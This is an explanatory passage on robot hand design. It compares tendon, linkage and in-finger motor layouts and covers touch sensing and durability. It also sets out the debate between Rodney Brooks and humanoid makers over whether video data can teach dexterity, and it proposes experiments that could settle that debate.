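Robot hands are much further behind human hands in touch sensing. *MIDAS Hand* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 700-gram research hand with 283 sensing points, each measuring force in three directions. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin. Figure says the fingertip sensors on its Figure 03 humanoid, announced in October 2025, can detect a three-gram weight, which exerts about 0.03 newtons of force. The company developed them after concluding that existing sensors could not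 withstand real-world use. It gives no joint count or grip force for the hand.

A working hand would reach the endurance figures quickly. At one grasp every ten seconds, it would make 2,880 grasps in an eight-hour shift and reach Honda's 450,000 cycles in about 156 shifts, or seven months of five-day weeks. Honda doesn't say that the hand failed at that point, so it may last longer. Rodney Brooks, who began building humanoids at MIT in 1992 and later sold thousands of robots to factories, writes in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025) that nobody has made jointed fingers robust, strong and long-lived enough for real industrial work. Some makers now design for rough treatment. Shadow Robot's *Shadow DEX EE Series Technical Specifications* (2026) describes hands meant to survive the unpredictable movements of an untrained neural network.

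Control is the hardest part to judge from a video. Torch-Hand threaded a needle and pulled a nail out of a board with a claw hammer, but it was replaying finger movements that the researchers had recorded from a person wearing a glove, and the robot arm was replaying recorded movements too. The demonstrations show that Torch-Hand's mechanics can do these jobs, but not that it could adapt if the nail were somewhere else. 1X says NEO can pick coins out of a wallet and plug in a USB-C charger, but gives no success rates and doesn't say which tasks the robot did without a person controlling it. Shaw, who designed LEAP, observes in the thesis *Designing and Teaching Dexterous Robot Hands* (2026) that robots still mostly handle objects with simple grippers or suction cups, in orderly settings.

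### Motors in the fingers, tendons and linkages

A designer who wants stronger, slimmer or more sensitive fingers has to decide where to put the motors and how to connect them to the joints.

In the WUJI and LEAP hands, the motors sit at the joints. Shaw finds this design easy to build, modify and simulate, but the fingers have to be thick enough to hold the motors. The motors are also small, so they can overheat under a sustained load, and they are close to where the fingers hit things.

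Tendons let the motors sit in the forearm, which has room for larger ones, so the fingers stay light. NEO's hand and CRAFT both work this way. Lin and colleagues compared CRAFT with a LEAP hand that used the same motors. CRAFT's finger resisted a pull of 15.29 newtons, nearly twice what LEAP's finger resisted. When both hands held a dumbbell of about 2.3 kilograms for an hour, CRAFT used roughly half as much current as LEAP, partly because friction in the tendons acted as a brake.

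But tendons can stretch, go slack and wear out, and their friction makes the force at the fingertip harder to control. Lin and colleagues found no loss of precision after CRAFT grasped a plush toy repeatedly for an hour. However, they calculated the error from sensors in the motors, which would not detect stretching between a motor and its joint.

Linkages use rigid rods instead of cords. In Torch-Hand, a motor in the palm turns a screw, the screw moves a slider, and the slider pushes a rod that bends the joint. If the screw's lead (the distance the slider moves per turn) is *p* and the motor's torque is τ, one turn takes 2πτ of work. Without friction, the force on the slider is therefore

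*F* = 2πτ / *p*.

If the motor's torque were 0.01 newton-metres and the screw's lead were one millimetre, the slider would push with about 63 newtons, so even a small motor can drive a strong finger. A screw with enough friction also locks when the motor stops. Li, Wang and colleagues credit this self-locking with helping Torch-Hand lift a 40-kilogram dumbbell. But the knuckles of its four fingers use ball screws, which have little friction and often turn back under load, so those joints may still need motor power to hold a load.

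A high gear ratio makes it harder for a hand to sense touch through its joint motors. Suppose friction inside a motor takes 0.001 newton-metres to overcome, and the fingertip is eight centimetres from the joint. With a gear ratio of 10:1, the friction at the joint is ten times as large, so a push of about 0.13 newtons on the fingertip turns the motor. At 200:1 it takes 2.5 newtons, and a lighter touch would go undetected because it would not turn the motor.

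1X uses gear ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1 so that contact forces reach the motors. NEO's fingers yield when something hits them, and the motors can measure the push. However, each motor has to produce more of the force itself, which is a good reason to use larger motors and put them in the forearm.

The needs of walking and gripping therefore conflict. The WUJI hand's non-backdrivable joints help it stand but make it less sensitive and less able to absorb a knock. NEO's hand is better suited to delicate work, but its motors are in the forearm, so, like other hands built that way, it can't detach and walk. If other humanoid makers follow 1X, the best hands for an arm will also be the hardest to make work on their own. Torch-Hand would be easier to make self-contained because all its motors are in the palm, though nobody has tried to make it walk.

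### The dispute over touch and training data

Engineers disagree about what mainly limits robot hands. Brooks emphasizes poor mechanics and the lack of touch sensing, while several humanoid companies expect their robots to learn dexterity largely by watching people.

Brooks bases his argument on earlier successes of machine learning. Speech recognition systems learned from vast amounts of data, but engineers first split the sound into short frames and frequency bands. Their methods came from telephone researchers, who had worked out what a listener needs to hear to understand speech. People have long recorded and transmitted sounds, pictures and writing, but they have no comparable way to record and replay touch. Since a video of somebody's hands doesn't show how hard each finger is pressing, Brooks concludes that visual data alone can't teach dexterity.

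He also describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

The experiment shows that touch is very useful, but the woman did light the match. She could still feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand, which many robots can't. But her usual technique relied on touch, and a robot that had practised without it might have found a better way to pick up matches.

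In September 2025, Figure said it could transfer skills to its robots "directly from everyday human video". Brooks also cites a report that Tesla was moving away from motion-capture suits and remote control for training its humanoid, Optimus. Instead, workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while doing jobs such as folding T-shirts.

According to Shaw, this could work because a robot hand is built much like a human one, so software can convert a person's finger movements into robot movements. The robot can then improve through practice. For harder tasks, Shaw collects better examples by having people control the robot's hands through motion capture.

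CRAFT provides some evidence for both sides. Its operators controlled it through a single camera that tracked their bodies, without gloves that would let them feel what the robot touched, and they succeeded in every test with fragile objects. So good control is possible without touch feedback, at least when a person is in control. But CRAFT's soft joints also kept the fingers from pressing too hard, so the success was partly due to better mechanics.

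The two sides have also moved closer together. Weeks after Brooks criticized Figure for relying on video, the company announced its sensitive fingertips. 1X says its new hands make data "the only barrier" to what its robots can do, but it made that claim after giving the hands touch-sensitive skin and force-sensing joints. 1X agrees with Brooks that a hand needs a sense of touch, but they disagree about whether the hands of 2026 already have a good enough one.

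Brooks, for his part, doesn't reject learning from images. In an older post, Brooks included it among five areas that need to advance together, as a way to prepare the hand before a grasp. The other four were mechanisms, skin, long-lasting sensors and software that adjusts the grip. But he remains pessimistic about the timetable. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, even if it improves markedly. (Both sides have a commercial interest. 1X, Figure and Tesla want to sell humanoids, and Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with them.)

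### Experiments that could separate the two sides

Researchers could measure how often a robot fails with unfamiliar objects as it gets more training data. A simple model for *n* demonstrations is

failure rate = *f* + *c* × *n*^(−*a*),

where *f* is the failure rate that remains however much data the robot gets, and *c* and *a* describe how quickly it approaches that floor. Suppose a robot fails 40 percent of the time after 1,000 demonstrations. If each tenfold increase in data halves the rate, to 20, 10 and then 5 percent, the floor is zero and data is the main barrier. If the rate instead falls to about 28, 21 and 18 percent, it is approaching a floor of 15 percent, and more data of the same kind will help very little.

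The same hand could go through this test twice, once with its touch sensors on and once with them off. If touch lowers the floor, Brooks is right that video leaves out something essential. If touch only helps the robot reach the same floor with fewer demonstrations, it shortens training but isn't what limits performance. 1X could run this test on NEO's hand, which already has the sensors.

In *Bigger Brains Need Better Senses*, Harper points to earlier reinforcement-learning work in which a simple signal for contact or no contact could be critical, helping when the joint angles didn't reveal that an object had moved. But a benefit in one training setup doesn't rule out that much more data could make up for the missing signal.

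Researchers could test the mechanics by having a skilled person control the hand. If the person succeeds where the learned policy fails, the policy is at fault. If both fail, the hand may be too weak or clumsy, or the person may not feel enough. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has built a device that would let the person feel more. According to Brooks, a person wears a robot hand about ten centimetres from their own and moves its fingers with theirs. The wearer feels resistance at the joints while sensors in the robot hand record the contacts.

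### What the ETH experiments add

In the ETH experiments, the WUJI hand carried its own weight on its fingers, but this is weak evidence about grip strength because standing needs only a small fraction of the force that the sellers list.

The result on control is more useful, because Kazemipour and colleagues trained policies that work through the hand's built-in position controller. Anyone training a WUJI hand to grasp objects could therefore start from the team's measurements of joint stiffness, delay and fingertip friction. The researchers reused the calibrated simulator for pressing keys and pushing the cube.

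Some settings would probably need to change for gripping. The 3-hertz filter would delay the fingers' response to a slipping object by roughly a twentieth of a second, long enough for an object in free fall to drop 1.2 centimetres. A higher cutoff would make the fingers react faster, but the researchers would have to recalibrate the simulator.

The policies work without touch sensing, and the experiments do not test whether adding it would help. The researchers could study this in simulation without buying any hardware, because the simulator already computes the force on each fingertip. They could give the policy those forces, or just a yes-or-no contact signal, and see whether the hand walks or presses keys more reliably.

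The real hand would need fingertip sensors that can survive being walked on. The DLR-Crawler had force sensors in its feet, so this is possible in principle. But Figure found that many tactile sensors can't withstand ordinary use, and walking on gravel may be harder on them. A humanoid maker might have to choose between very sensitive fingertips and fingertips that can also serve as feet.

Wear would be easier to measure. Li, Wang and colleagues checked Torch-Hand's precision by driving its joints to the same end position 50 times and measuring the fingertip's position with a dial indicator. The ETH researchers could run this test on their hand before and after ten hours of walking. At two steps a second, each finger would take 72,000 steps. They could run the same test on a second WUJI hand before and after 72,000 grasps on an arm, to see whether a step wears the joints more than a grasp.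 They should also inspect both sides of the fingertips, because the hand sometimes stood on the nail side in simulation, and a worn pad could weaken its grip.

Testing the hand's grasp wouldn't require a new hand either, only an arm and some objects. In Torch-Hand's test of 33 human grasp types, each grasp had to hold an object for ten seconds without visible slipping. Researchers could run the same test on the WUJI hand before and after its ten-hour walk. This would test the hardware, so replayed finger movements would be enough.

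A test of learned control would need objects that were not in the training data, with several attempts at each, as in Handroid's grasping test. Tool use could come after that. To drive a screw with a screwdriver, the hand would have to keep its grip while the screw resisted and the handle turned. This would be much harder for a policy without touch than pressing an arrow key.
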